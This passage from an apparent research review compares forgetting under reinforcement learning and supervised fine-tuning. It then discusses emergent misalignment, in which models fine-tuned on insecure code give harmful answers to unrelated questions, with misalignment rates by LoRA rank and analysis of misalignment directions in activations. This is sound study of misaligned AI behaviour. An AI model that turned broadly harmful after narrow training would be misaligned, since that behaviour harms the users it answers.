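Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) cites Shenfeld and colleagues, who found this when the two methods did equally well on the new task. *CFA* (2026) trained four text-only models with reinforcement learning on one task each and found that their average scores on other tests changed by less than one point. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct refused 98.3% of harmful requests both before and after training on GSM8K.

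Forgetting grew when the new task conflicted with pretrained behaviour. For example, training on arithmetic with swapped operators cut the GSM8K score from 25.5 to 13.8. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) also found catastrophic forgetting over longer sequences of tasks under both training signals, and argues that earlier tests used tasks that were too narrow or too likely to appear in the pretraining data.

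Adewuyi and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning causes more forgetting when it can change only a random subset of the weights. Their argument builds on *The Path Not Taken*, which found that ordinary RLVR mostly leaves the principal weights alone. A random mask includes some of these weights and forces training to use them. They did not test this, and there seems to be no published test yet.

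The conjecture is plausible even if RLVR does not actively avoid principal weights. If rounding explains why these weights rarely change, full fine-tuning protects them only because its steps are so small. A random 1% mask uses a learning rate 100 times as high, so the principal weights in the mask lose this protection.

The Fisher-matrix argument suggests another risk. Most of the extra length of a sparse update lies in directions that hardly affect the answers to the training prompts but may affect the answers to other prompts.

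The closest evidence points the other way, since training random subsets of RoBERTa's parameters caused only slightly more forgetting than full fine-tuning. But those runs were supervised and used a much smaller model. A direct test in RLVR would have to compare models with equal scores on the new task. It should also include a conflicting task or a sequence of tasks, because a single ordinary maths task may cause too little forgetting to show a difference.

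### Few parameters and broad changes in behaviour

Emergent misalignment is one effect outside the trained task. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with hidden security flaws and found that the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) repeated this with 6,000 insecure code examples on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and varied the number of trainable parameters.

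Each model answered eight open questions that did not mention code, and another language model judged 800 sampled answers. The table gives the share of answers that were both coherent and misaligned. The parameter counts were calculated from the model's published dimensions.

| What is trained | Trainable parameters | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 8.4 million | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 67 million | 7.4% |
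| LoRA, rank 32 | 270 million | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 540 million | 1.3% |
| All weights | 32 billion | 0.3% |

The smallest update, about 0.03% of the model's size, changed the model's general behaviour the most. It also fit the training task less well, since every rank-64 adapter reached a lower training loss than every rank-1 adapter.

Each LoRA row comes from one run, and the full fine-tuning figure pools four. Misalignment stayed at or below 0.75% in all five seeds with full fine-tuning, but rank 32 produced clear misalignment in four of five. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, rank 1 learned nothing and the ordering disappeared. Drake and Eberstadt therefore attribute the pattern to rank and learning rate together.

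Their explanation is that a model can learn to write insecure code as a separate skill through a large update, while a small update instead strengthens a general tendency towards bad behaviour left over from pretraining. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, from the research organization FAR.AI, also warns that LoRA may carry safety risks that ordinary training does not.

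The weight changes give this explanation some support. Drake and Eberstadt computed a misalignment direction from the difference between the model's internal activations on misaligned and aligned answers. The rank-32 update pointed along this direction 3.7 times as strongly as chance, and the full update 1.4 times. However, the updates showed no such concentration along a misalignment direction that they built without their evaluation data.

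This pattern doesn't hold for all models or training data. In the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, training on insecure code made at most about 2% of answers misaligned at every rank. Full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice made about 22% of the 32-billion-weight model's answers misaligned. The number of trained parameters therefore doesn't predict how far a change in behaviour will spread, even within one model.

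Researchers had already used rank-1 adapters to study misalignment. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted a misalignment direction from a rank-1 fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and removed it from that model and two related ones. The Alignment Forum post *emergent misalignment on a budget* reports that LoRA on a single layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct was enough to cause emergent misalignment. The choice of layer can also matter, since the effect was strongest in layers 21 and 41 of the four tested.

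### What studies of random masks have measured

The evidence that only the number of trainable parameters matters comes almost entirely from accuracy on the trained task or a similar one. Ploner and Akbik looked beyond this, but with one small model and one subset size. Hui and colleagues measured factual knowledge and performance on sequences of tasks, but they trained half of the model and chose whole matrices. No one appears to have tested how random masks affect refusals, emergent misalignment or the variety of answers.

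Emergent misalignment would make a good test because rank-1 LoRA differs from full fine-tuning both in training few parameters and in restricting each matrix to a single direction of change. Training a random mask of 8.4 million weights on the same insecure code, at the mask's own best learning rate, would keep the number of parameters small without that restriction. If this also produced misaligned answers about 10% of the time, the small number of parameters would be the likely cause.
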